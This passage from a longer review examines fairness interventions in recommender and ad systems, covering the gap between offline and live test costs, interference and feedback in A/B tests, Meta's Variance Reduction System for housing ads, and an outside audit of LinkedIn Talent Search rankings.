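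### Are live costs smaller than offline ones?

Performance losses from fairness methods look much smaller in live tests than in offline experiments. In the offline experiments on exposure, the best method lost between 5.7% and 13.5% of NDCG. Live tests mostly report changes too small to detect. But NDCG does not measure messages or sales. For example, ranking men (M) and women (W) in the order M W M W W gives an NDCG 7.4% lower than M M M W W, yet a recruiter who reads all five profiles may contact the same people either way.

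The live interventions were also often small. DualRec controlled 2% of exposure, Google's penalty concerned a tiny group of items, and Pinterest changed only requests related to fashion, beauty and, for products, weddings. The offline method, by contrast, tried to spread exposure evenly among all providers. Spotify's estimates suggest that the size of the intervention matters a great deal, since a moderate weight on fairness had almost no effect on satisfaction and a full weight had a very large effect. LinkedIn's rule is the main exception, because it changed the lists for a random half of the tool's recruiters, and two thirds of searches had previously fallen short of its standard.

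Another possible reason is that deployed systems are not on the best attainable trade-off curve. Silva and colleagues suggest this for Pinterest, because diversity and engagement sometimes rose together. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if companies selectively published favourable tests.

None of these companies' fairness papers tested one method both on a public benchmark dataset and in a deployed system with the same measure of performance. Such a test would provide the most direct evidence. Geyik and colleagues' offline tests of DetGreedy used only artificial candidates, with a million simulated rankings for each number of groups. They chose simulation partly because clicks in a real log depend on each candidate's position. Nandy and colleagues also combined a simulation with a live test. Beutel and colleagues, Silva and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues used only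 their companies' own systems and data.

*ConAlign* comes closest, with offline experiments on three real datasets and a live test on Kuaishou. However, it aims to estimate users' interests better, not to improve fairness between groups, and its offline and live versions used different underlying models. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* notes that offline gains from two earlier ranking models had consistently carried over to live tests. That is encouraging for accuracy measured on a company's own data, but it doesn't help predict from film ratings how much a fairness rule would reduce performance.

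DetGreedy's pseudocode is thirteen lines long, so anyone can run the algorithm on a public dataset. To compare those results with LinkedIn's 2018 test, readers would also need LinkedIn to publish how much NDCG its lists lost during the test, but its paper reports only the results for messages.

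## Effects that short live tests miss

The companies' live tests lasted one to ten weeks, and most compared two random groups of users. This works well when a change affects only the people who get it. But a provider-fairness rule also changes how much attention each provider gets, and both groups of users see the same providers. The treatment of one group can therefore affect the other, which experimenters call interference.

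### One creator and two groups of users

Suppose a new creator on a video app posts ten videos and gets 100 views a week from each half of the users. The operator tests a rule that doubles her views in one half. Her total rises from 200 to 300, which encourages her to post twelve videos. Both halves can watch the two extra videos, so comparing the halves shows no difference in how many she posts. Full rollout would raise her total to 400 views, and she might post fourteen videos, but the test would have missed all of that increase.

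If treated users like her videos less than the ones they replaced, they will watch less than the control half. The test then captures this immediate loss but not the extra supply, so it makes the rule look worse than it is. The error can also go the other way. Her extra views are taken from other creators, who may post less, and the test doesn't detect this because both halves lose those videos equally.

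Engineers at Google dealt with this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Term Value of Exploration*). Each group of users could see only its own random share of the videos. One group had the usual recommender, while the other had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. The team kept the shares in proportion, for example 5% of users with 5% of videos, because 5% of users could hardly affect how a whole catalogue performed.

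Su and colleagues then counted the videos that found an audience after leaving the reserved slots. In the treated group, 119% more videos passed 100 positive responses within a week, and about 50% more passed 10,000 within three months. The weekly gap widened over time because creators in the treated group made more videos that found an audience. They report that ordinary A/B tests of such policies often show neutral or negative effects on engagement.

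In a separate four-week test, some users could not see a random part of the catalogue. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This suggests that users benefit from a larger supply of videos, but hiding random videos is not quite the reverse of encouraging new creators. No single test traced the effect of the reserved slots through to users' satisfaction.

### Randomising creators instead

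An operator can also boost some creators and compare them with the rest, and sometimes this is the only option. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023), a case study of the Chinese video app Douyin, describes features that the platform can introduce only creator by creator, even though many of its key metrics concern viewers.

When a test treats only some creators, they compete with untreated ones for the same slots. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, ran such a test of a new algorithm for choosing promoted videos on Weixin Channels, Tencent's short-video service. Treated videos made up half of the total but got 56% of the exposure, 27% more than the untreated ones. A full rollout could not produce this gain, because each promotional slot holds one video under either algorithm.

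To find the true effect, Zhan and colleagues split viewers and creators into three separate markets. One ran the creator test, one ran only the new algorithm, and one ran only the old algorithm. For one outcome, the creator test showed a significant gain, but comparing the other two markets showed a significant loss, so relying on the creator test would have led the platform to adopt the worse algorithm. They also developed a statistical correction that models the competition between videos, and its estimates were close to the true effects.

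A test like this would probably overstate how much a fairness rule for small sellers helps them. The small sellers boosted in the test would gain partly at the expense of small sellers who weren't, and that part of the gain would disappear once every small seller had the same boost.

### The price of separate markets

Separate markets, which Kwai used to test DualRec, prevent this competition but give each viewer less to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) measured the resulting harm at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. All the groups had the same algorithm, so any difference between them came from the design of the test.

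In the reference group, 10% of viewers could see new posts from 70% of creators. A second group had 10% of viewers and 10% of creators, and a third group had 2% of each. The table gives the change in engagement with new and little-seen posts, compared with the reference group.

| Measure | 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | 2% of viewers, 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Story views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
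| Viewing time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Views of at least ten seconds | −16.7% | −38.5% |
| Stories watched to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

Losses over the whole feed were about a tenth as large, partly because viewers turned to established content. But a test of a rule for new creators is meant to measure new posts.

Shen and colleagues explain the loss by the quality of the best match that remains. If excellent matches are rare but much better than the rest, keeping a fraction p of the catalogue causes a loss of

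1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means that the rare matches stand out more. For stories watched to the end, they estimated α at 9.2. Going from 70% of creators to 10% keeps a seventh of the catalogue, and 1 − (1/7)^(1/9.2) is 19%. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula, so under this assumption growth would not solve the problem.

The team used the 19% figure to estimate α, so the formula's match with it is not evidence for the formula. A separate test that hid 10% of the whole catalogue from each viewer is a fairer check. The formula predicted a 1.1% fall in stories watched to the end, and the observed fall was 0.9% (±0.7 percentage points). However, it underestimated the loss in the smallest market, predicting 32% when the actual loss was 42%.

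In a real experiment, both groups would have equally reduced catalogues, so most of the loss would cancel out in the comparison, but the operator would still be testing the rule on a poorer platform. At Snap, the design reduced only the supply of new posts. A rule that replaced established posts with new ones would probably look worse than it is, because the available new posts would suit viewers less well. Small markets also produce noisier results, so a real loss is easier to miss. To keep the loss of viewing time below 5%, each group would need 47% of the platform, so only one such experiment could run at a time.

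In the same study, creators in the 10% market got 32.1% less viewing time for their new posts than creators with access to 70% of the audience, and they posted 2.4% less. In the 2% market, the figures were 46.3% and 3.6%. A 10% loss of viewing time thus went with roughly 0.8% fewer posts. If creators respond to gains as they do to losses, the creator in the example, whose views rose by half, would post about 4% more rather than 20% more. However, new creators may respond more strongly than average, and the experiment lasted only two months.

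### When an intervention retrains the recommender

A recommender learns from users' responses to what it has shown them, so even a temporary change to the ranking affects the data used for its next update. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 intervention meant to reduce late-night use, not to improve fairness. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users raised the scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did this for a random 10% of users, boosting at most one video for each.

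Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with a control group of 100,000. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use remained about 1% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. The share of gaming videos in treated users' recommendations was also about 4% higher than in the control group's, during the campaign and afterwards, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower.

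Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. Because it rarely showed them celebrity videos, it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then showed more of what celebrity fans tend to watch. The categories that gained most in recommendations were generally those that had appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign, which supports this explanation. People also became more likely to play almost everything they were shown, whereas if the reminders had only advertised celebrity content, the increase should have been concentrated in those categories. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

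Randomisation makes the rise in use hard to dispute, but the explanation is less certain. Only 18% of treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the estimates imply that a single short video raised late-night use by 93% among people who received it because of the campaign. That seems a lot. The share of gaming videos also rose more than the share of celebrity videos. The researchers inferred the retraining from what users were shown and did not examine the model.

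The same mechanism probably applies to fairness rules, although the percentages do not. A rule that promotes neglected providers also collects responses to items that the recommender seldom showed. If the old scores were too low, the new data will raise them and the rule will have less to correct, so its effect on performance should improve after the test. If users ignore the promoted items, their scores will fall, and the rule will have to override the model by a wider margin. Some of the change may also reach the control group, because the same model is trained on data from both groups, so Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds.

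### Job seekers who might leave

A fairer distribution of attention might also persuade people to stay on a platform. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) tested a similar idea on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service run by a Tokyo company, where recruiters see a ranked list of candidates and can message them. The new ranking raised the scores of candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages and had a reasonable chance of a match. The boost was smaller for candidates who already often appeared near the top. Ute and colleagues say they wanted to retain users, not to meet a fairness criterion.

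For four weeks in late 2025, about 3,000 recruiters used the new ranking and another 3,000 used the old one. The two groups could not be given entirely separate candidates. Each group saw between 20,000 and 21,000 candidates in the analysis, and roughly 14,000 of these appeared in both groups' lists.

The odds of leaving were 4.3% lower among candidates seen by recruiters with the new ranking, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). If the boost helped people to stay, it also helped many who counted towards the control group, so the comparison understates the benefit. Among candidates seen by only one group of recruiters, the odds were 5.2% lower, again not significantly. The boost affects how many recruiters see a candidate, and therefore who remains in this smaller sample, which could bias this comparison. The experiment found no sign that more companies left, though it was too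 imprecise to rule out a modest increase.

### Fair lists and growing gaps

Some consequences may take years to appear, so researchers have simulated them. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulates suggestions for new connections in a network of 1,000 people. The majority group makes up 65% of the network, and its members start with 30% more connections on average.

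The simulation assumes that people with larger networks receive suggestions more often and are more likely to act on them. It also assumes that people are more likely to connect if they already have connections in common or similar profiles. Each list of suggestions contains 20 people, and the simulation runs for 2,500 steps.

Without a fairness rule, the majority's lead in average connections doubled from 30% to 60%. Akpinar and colleagues then required equal average exposure for the two groups, which reduced the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the membership. The gap in average connections still grew, though more slowly, and minority members gained only about two more connections each than without the rule. A rule that equalised expected connections instead of exposure gave them 2.6 more.

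Both rules control who appears in the lists, but not who receives them. Each new connection enlarges the networks of both the person who received the suggestion and the person suggested. Under the rule for expected connections, majority members made up 65.4% of the people suggested in successful matches, almost exactly their share of the membership. But they accounted for 68.7% of all additions to people's networks, so they must have made up about 72% of the people who received the successful suggestions.

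The change in the gap in percentage terms is less clear. Their initial lead gave majority members about 71% of all connections at the start. Getting 68.7% of the new ones should have reduced that share, yet the paper reports that it rose. Both statements can be true only if the majority did much better in the later steps, when more connections were forming.

The paper also analyses a simpler model in which one person joins at each step and makes one connection. The minority makes up 35% of the members. If people accept 70% of suggestions from their own group and 30% from the other group, the minority's long-run share of all connections is 32.2% without a rule and 33.3% with equal exposure. Equal exposure therefore closes about two fifths of the gap. To close the rest, a rule has to change as the network changes.

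These results depend heavily on the assumption that well-connected people receive and use more suggestions. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a very large network might stop looking for new connections. There appears to be no published long-run test of their rules on a real network. The closest work is *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time* (2024), which compared several recommendation algorithms on data from three real social networks and found that visibility became more equal over time. This is only mildly reassuring, because network sizes diverged in the simulation even though visibility was nearly equal.

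A short test can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) simulated a network that suggests friends of friends. At first, the suggestions made the number of connections per person more equal, but in the long run they made it much less equal. The effect persisted after the suggestions stopped, because people kept meeting others through the connections they had already made.

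Fairness early in a platform's life may have lasting effects, however. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) simulates viewers who follow a creator only if she is better than everyone they already follow. Its proposed rule shows every ordered pair of creators to equal numbers of viewers in the first two rounds. Each creator then ended up at least as popular as her quality deserved in 80% or more of the runs, compared with 57% for the least fortunate creator under an ordinary popularity-based recommender. Viewers were no less satisfied, but the model assumes that they all agree about quality. The benefit was also smaller on platforms whose history already favoured some creators, as it does on most established platforms.

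### Which way the errors point

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a review of feedback in recommenders, concludes that no fairness intervention is beneficial everywhere. The error in a short test also depends on the feedback involved:

| Effect | Loss in performance measured by a short test |
|---|---|
| Promoted creators supply more to both groups of users | Too high |
| Creators who lose views supply less to both groups | Too low |
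| Treated and untreated creators compete for places | Unknown, and possibly of the wrong sign |
| Separate markets contain fewer good new posts | Probably too high, and noisier |
| The recommender learns that it had underrated promoted items | Too high |
| The recommender learns that users dislike promoted items | Too low |
| Both groups of recruiters see the same candidates | Unknown |
| Well-connected people keep gaining more connections | Unknown, but the gain in fairness looks too large |

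Google's experiment suggests that rules promoting new creators on video platforms cause a smaller lasting loss than short live tests measure. Snap's figures suggest that the response from creators is modest, at least over two months. No comparable evidence exists for hiring.

In LinkedIn's 2018 test of gender-balanced candidate lists, the half of recruiters who saw the balanced lists and the control half could contact the same people. If the first group wrote to more women, those women may have had less time to answer the control half, which would make the balancing rule look better than it was. But more men would have been free to answer the control half, which would make the rule look worse. Outsiders cannot tell from LinkedIn's totals which effect was larger.

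## Meta's housing ads: a legally required system and an outside test

Outsiders know more about how Meta delivers housing ads in the United States because a public court filing contains the fairness targets and anyone can buy test ads.

Ad delivery is a form of recommendation. When someone scrolls through Facebook or Instagram, Meta gathers the ads whose advertisers want to reach that person, narrows them down in stages and ranks the rest, partly by a model's estimate of how likely the person is to click. Unlike the ranking on a jobs page, this one also depends on how much an ad impression (one showing of the ad to one person) is worth to each advertiser. User fairness here concerns whether women and men, or Black and White users, get their share of access to housing ads, rather than the quality of a list.

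### From news reports to a settlement

ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. Removing such options was not enough, because the platform still chooses who in the advertiser's target audience sees an ad. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues isolated this choice by buying pairs of ads with the same targeting, and found that delivery was skewed by gender and race. Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, that year, but a later audit found that its tools for building audiences were still biased. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* and add their own test.

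The US housing department investigated Meta and charged it with discrimination, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* describes the suit as the first federal case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The government objected to options that let advertisers target by protected traits, a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and the algorithm that delivered the ads.

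The parties settled on the day of the filing. Meta agreed to stop using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads, build a new delivery system and pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case. Meta denied any wrongdoing in the agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022). The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement's practical effect depended mostly on the new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

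### How the VRS changes an auction

The VRS compares two sets of percentages for each ad. One of them, the eligible ratio, is the target. It is each group's share of all the ads, of any kind, seen in the last 30 days by people who fit the advertiser's criteria. This gives more weight to people who use Facebook a lot. Suppose a landlord's ad is open to 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and in the past month the women saw 600 ads each and the men 400. The eligible ratio is then 60% women and 40% men, even though the groups are the same size.

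The delivery ratio is each group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible ratio is 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, and the delivery ratio is 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men for delivery to match the eligible ratio. It is not variance in the statistical sense. Meta calculates this variance separately for gender, which users state themselves, and for race, which Meta estimates in four categories from surnames and postcodes using a method called BISG.

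To move those impressions, the VRS intervenes in the auction that decides which ad appears. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Meta's engineers, give the formula:

total bid = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

The advertiser bid is the value of the impression to the advertiser, and the quality bid reflects the user's experience of the ad. If a housing ad has an advertiser bid of 2.00 and a quality bid of 0.50, its total is 2.50. If the strongest rival's total is 3.00, a multiplier of 1.25 on the housing ad's advertiser bid would bring the two level.

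A neural network determines when to apply a multiplier, based on the direction of the ad's current imbalance and an embedding that summarises the user's behaviour. Meta leaves gender, race and anything derived from them out of the embedding, but the network can only work by learning which kinds of behaviour are more common in which group. Training rewards the network for raising bids on people from an under-served group and penalises it for raising bids on others. To protect users' privacy, Meta adds random noise to the counts of impressions by group and updates them only in batches.

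Timmaraju and colleagues tried two versions. The first can only raise bids, using a fixed multiplier that would have put a housing ad at the top of about 40% of past auctions. The second can also lower bids, using a multiplier that would have put the ad at the bottom of about 85% of past auctions.

The system has separate networks for gender and race, and it raises a bid only if both vote to raise it. The paper does not discuss how this affects combinations of race and gender. If an ad has reached too few women and too few Black users, both networks should vote to raise the bid for a Black woman. For a Black man or a White woman, the votes are tied, and the second version lowers the bid. The ad could therefore gain impressions among Black women while losing them among the other three combinations of race and gender.

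### The targets and Meta's own results

The settlement sets a minimum for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within 10% or within 5%, so not every ad has to be balanced. A January 2023 letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) lists targets that rose in three steps during that year. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the gender target at the 10% threshold rose from 82.6% in April to 91.7% in December, and the race target rose from 72.2% to 81.0%. Slightly lower targets applied to all ads with at least 300 impressions.

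Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, covers May to August 2024. Meta met all the targets. These are the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Measure | Final target | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, variance within 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, variance within 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance within 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
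| Estimated race, variance within 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Before that, Meta had tested the system offline, by replaying logged auctions in a simplified copy of its ad system, and live, in a two-week A/B test. The table shows how much each version reduced the number of ads with a variance above 10%.

| Version | Gender, offline | Gender, live | Race, offline | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
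| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

This is a rare case of a company publishing offline and live results for one fairness method on the same measure. The version that did better in simulation also did better live, but both versions worked less well than the simulation predicted. For gender, 8% of the non-compliant ads were predicted to remain under the better version, but 24% did. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap to the demands of running the system live and to a simulator that did not fully reproduce the auctions. Since this simulation was built from Meta's own logs, it is hard to expect offline tests on film ratings to predict live results more accurately.

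The comparison covers only the gain in fairness. The paper does not report how the VRS affected clicks, prices, Meta's revenue or the number of people who saw an ad, so for two years nobody outside the company had measured the loss in performance.

### The same ad with and without the VRS

Imana and colleagues found a way to measure part of it as ordinary advertisers. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, and the declaration switches on the VRS. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken the rules, but the researchers could declare other ads as housing. This let them run the same ad twice, once with the VRS and once without.

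The test used six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. The hair product ad was likely to go mostly to Black women and the golf ad to White men, so any correction would be easy to see. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. Testing all six ads for both race and gender with three audiences took 36 pairs of copies, for a total budget of at most $1,440.

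Each audience list contained 30,000 people from North Carolina's public voter file, split equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta reports the region where people saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers took Black voters from one set of regions and White voters from another. They could then infer a viewer's race from the region. They targeted the two copies of an ad to separate audiences so the copies would not bid against each other.

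The VRS reduced variance. Without it, all 18 ads were more than 10% from the target for race, but with it all 18 were within 10%, and 15 were within 5%. Gender needed less correction, since 15 of the 18 ads were within 5% even without the VRS.

This result is somewhat circular. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average delivery of their own VRS ads (42% Black and 58% White, 45% men and 55% women), and ads are bound to look close to their own average. But the estimate is probably about right, because the people on the researchers' lists whom Meta had matched to accounts were 43% Black and 45% male.

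On average, the ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. These are largely the same finding, because reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 10.9%. Averaging over ads can account for the rest of the increase.

These figures are an uncertain guide to real housing ads. The researchers report no confidence interval for either average. None of the ads was for housing, and $20 campaigns lasting one day may not be typical. The VRS took a few hours to start working, so it had to correct an early imbalance in the remaining hours. In a campaign of several weeks, it could do this more gradually. The housing label also brings other restrictions, mostly on targeting. Both copies had the same targeting, but if Meta treats housing ads differently in some other way, the test could not separate that effect from the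 effect of the VRS. Still, the loss appeared in most of the pairs, and a landlord with a small budget is in much the same position as the researchers.

Imana and colleagues also examined who lost impressions in the six pairs for the hair product ad. As intended, the VRS reduced the number of Black users and women who saw it. But in four of the six pairs, fewer people in the other group saw it too. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, which harms only the better-off group. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. (The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men and say that it does not affect their conclusions.) Six pairs of one ad can't show how often this happens, but they do show that the gap can shrink without anybody seeing more ads.

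Meta also extended the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label. With a housing label, its audience was 43–44% Black. With a job or credit label, it was 55–60% Black, close to the 60–65% with no label, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta has not published targets for job and credit ads, and this test of a single ad suggests that the VRS was much weaker for them than for housing ads, where Meta had to report its results.

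### What the compliance targets leave out

An advertiser that wants tenants cares about reach, the number of different people who see its ad, but under the settlement variance is calculated from impressions. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman therefore has no gender variance if the target is 50:50. They recommend calculating variance from reach instead.

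The targets also don't set a minimum number of impressions, so Meta can meet them by showing an ad less often to the group that was seeing too much of it. The reduced reach in the paired test is therefore compatible with full compliance.

Coverage also gives every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. To test how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political ads from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, as a stand-in for housing ads. The 81% target for race allows 19% of ads to miss the 10% threshold. Those ads would account for about 19% of impressions if they were a random selection, but 78.9% if they were the ones with the most impressions.

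Nobody has shown that Meta exempts its largest advertisers, and Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence against it. Coverage for gender was 95.1% among ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 93.7% with smaller ads included, so the smaller ads missed the threshold more often. But this comparison puts ads with 2,000 impressions in the same group as ads with two million.

The 10% threshold is also loose for small groups. If Black users make up 8% of an ad's eligible audience and receive none of its impressions, the variance is 8%, and the ad passes. It would fail the 5% threshold, but only 61% of ads have to meet that threshold for race, so Meta can have many such ads and still comply.

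Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, adds that the VRS considers only race and gender, and treats them separately. Suppose Black men, Black women, White men and White women each account for a quarter of the impressions in an ad's eligible audience. If half of the ad's impressions go to Black men and half to White women, the split by race and by gender matches that of the eligible audience. Both variances are then zero, although Black women and White men never see the ad. Ebadolahi also objects that the target depends on earlier ad delivery, because it is based on impressions from the last 30 days, and that nobody asks users which ads they want.

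### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse was meant to verify compliance independently. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a table with the number of impressions by group for each housing ad, in both the eligible audience and the actual one. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from this table, and its results differed from Meta's by 0.0% on every target.

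That agreement shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. Guidehouse had no access to the individual records behind the table, so it could not confirm that the numbers in it were right. It also created artificial data representing ten days of housing ads and used them to examine how Meta sampled users, added noise and estimated race. Coverage was sensitive to the minimum BISG probability Meta requires before assigning someone to a group. Guidehouse accepted Meta's cut-off of 50% as standard practice. It also found that some samples of users were too small and that the calculation left out some impressions, but the possible effect was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its targets.

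Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no cost information, according to Imana and colleagues, so it could not have discovered that advertisers were paying more for each person reached. Imana and colleagues recommend checking whether large ads missed the thresholds more often than small ones, which Guidehouse could have done because the table listed impressions for every ad.

### Splitting the budget

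Balanced delivery might cost more however it is achieved. To find out, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the total with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. They repeated this comparison 36 times with the same six ads.

In the vast majority of the comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more White users, more women and more men, at a lower cost per person. The researchers plot the individual results but don't give an average gain. A method cannot be on the best attainable trade-off curve if another reaches more people in every group for the same money, so at least part of the loss under the VRS came from the way Meta built it.

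The experiment does not establish that splitting would satisfy the settlement. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach, and the results cover reach and cost but not variance. The researchers also did not compare split campaigns with an ordinary campaign without the VRS, so balanced delivery may still cost more than ordinary delivery.

Splitting budgets by race and gender also faces practical obstacles. Landlords do not know the race of the people they advertise to, and Meta does not let them select an audience by gender for a housing ad. With two genders and four racial categories, a $20 budget would have to cover eight campaigns. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the same estimates of race as the VRS. But the Justice Department's letter restricts those estimates to aggregate measurements, and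 splitting a budget requires assigning each person to a group, so Meta would probably have needed new terms. The researchers offer the method as evidence that better ones exist, not as a finished replacement.

A simpler change would keep the VRS but prevent it from reducing an ad's total impressions. Meta could also pay part of the cost by changing how it sets prices. Under the present design, if Meta spent both $20 budgets in full, it earned the same from the ad with the VRS as from the ad without it. An A/B test that tracked only revenue from these ads could have found a "neutral" effect, like those other companies reported. Advertisers got fewer viewers for their money, and some people missed an ad they would otherwise have seen, but the compliance targets did not measure either effect.

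### Meta's position and the end of the settlement

Meta presents the VRS as a response to a problem that its ban on discriminatory targeting could not solve. Even without such targeting, Meta explains, people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad, and the system is meant to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. In *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), Meta also acknowledges that the approach raises new policy questions. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded in January 2023 that the system would substantially reduce the variances between the two audiences, and by the settlement's measure it did. Meta's and the department's statements came before the 2025 evaluation and do not address its findings on reach and cost.

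The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and there is no public sign of an extension. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, lists nothing after January 2023. The latest reviewer's report on the Justice Department's case page is from October 2024, which Guidehouse updated that December, but the page dates from January 2025.

It is unclear whether the VRS is still running. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for developers updated in May 2026, still requires advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads and limits their targeting, but it does not mention the VRS. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only minor edits to Meta's help page on these categories in early September, more than two months after the settlement's end date. The label that used to switch on the VRS therefore still exists,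 and researchers could find out whether it still changes who sees an ad by repeating the paired test, for which Imana and colleagues have published their data.

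## Outside audits of live rankings: LinkedIn Talent Search

Imana and colleagues could measure the effect of Meta's system because declaring an ad as housing turned it on. LinkedIn's candidate search offers no similar control, so an outsider can only run searches, record who appears where and compare the lists with a standard. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) did this between December 2024 and May 2025 in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They studied the product in which LinkedIn had introduced its gender-balancing rule, DetGreedy, after the live test of 2018. To their knowledge, nobody outside the company had examined it before.

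### 78 searches through a cheaper account

The researchers used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month, because the full version of LinkedIn's recruiting tool costs many thousands of dollars per recruiter a year. They ran the audit without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. A program entered the searches and copied the details shown for each candidate. It never opened a profile, because LinkedIn adjusts later rankings based on what a recruiter looks at. The researchers recorded about 26,000 candidates in 78 searches and repeated most of the searches on five consecutive days.

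Forty general searches each consisted of a job title, such as civil engineer or paralegal, limited to the New York metropolitan area, and the program recorded the first 200 candidates. The other 38 imitated searches a recruiter would run for a particular vacancy. For most of these, a language model turned a real job posting into a detailed search, which the researchers then narrowed until fewer than 1,000 people matched, because Recruiter Lite displays at most 1,000. The difference matters because LinkedIn's balancing target was each gender's share of all matching candidates. An outsider can count nearly all of them in a narrow search but can see only the top of the list in a general one.

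Some candidates were missing even from the narrow searches. Recruiter Lite hides the details of anyone more than three connections away from the account holder. Among the first 200 results, it hid 125 carpenters but no software developers. Behzad and colleagues skipped the hidden candidates because a Recruiter Lite customer could not contact them. This is reasonable for measuring what such a customer sees, but it is a problem for testing LinkedIn's rule, which may have balanced the list with the hidden candidates included.

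Skew is sensitive to small errors in a group's desired share, so the main skew analysis uses only the 12 narrow searches in which at most about 1% of candidates were hidden. Eleven of these searches are for jobs in software, data, artificial intelligence or digital design, and the twelfth is for a business development manager in the engineering industry, so they don't represent the job market as a whole.

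### Women on the first page

In nearly every narrow search, women were under-represented in the top 25 places, which make up the first page. The gap narrowed lower in the list, and Behzad and colleagues describe it as close to zero after about rank 75. In the 12 searches with almost no hidden candidates, women's skew ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5, while men's mostly stayed between −0.4 and 0.4. Some of that difference arises because gaining or losing one place changes the skew more for a smaller group. For example, if women are due five of 25 places but get four, their skew is −0.22, while men's is only 0.05.

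The paper's description of the gaps as "close to zero" understates them. The description relies on heat maps whose colours cover gaps of up to 80 percentage points in either direction, so a gap of five points looks almost white. The averages in the paper's appendix show that the gap did not shrink in the narrow searches, where women's share was 4.6 points too low in the top 25 and 5.3 points too low in the top 100. In the general searches, it shrank from 4.3 points to 2.6.

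The gap at the top is also smaller than it looks. When the researchers put the same candidates in random order, women still came out 2.7 points short in the top 25, and men 3.1 points short. Both can fall short at once, apparently because hidden candidates take up places but count towards neither gender. Women's actual shortfall exceeded the random-order shortfall by 1.6 to 1.9 points, less than half a place on a page of 25. This excess could be due to chance, because the gaps had a standard deviation of about 9 points between searches, which gives an average over some thirty searches a standard error of about 1.6 points. The heat maps suggest a more consistent disadvantage than these averages do.

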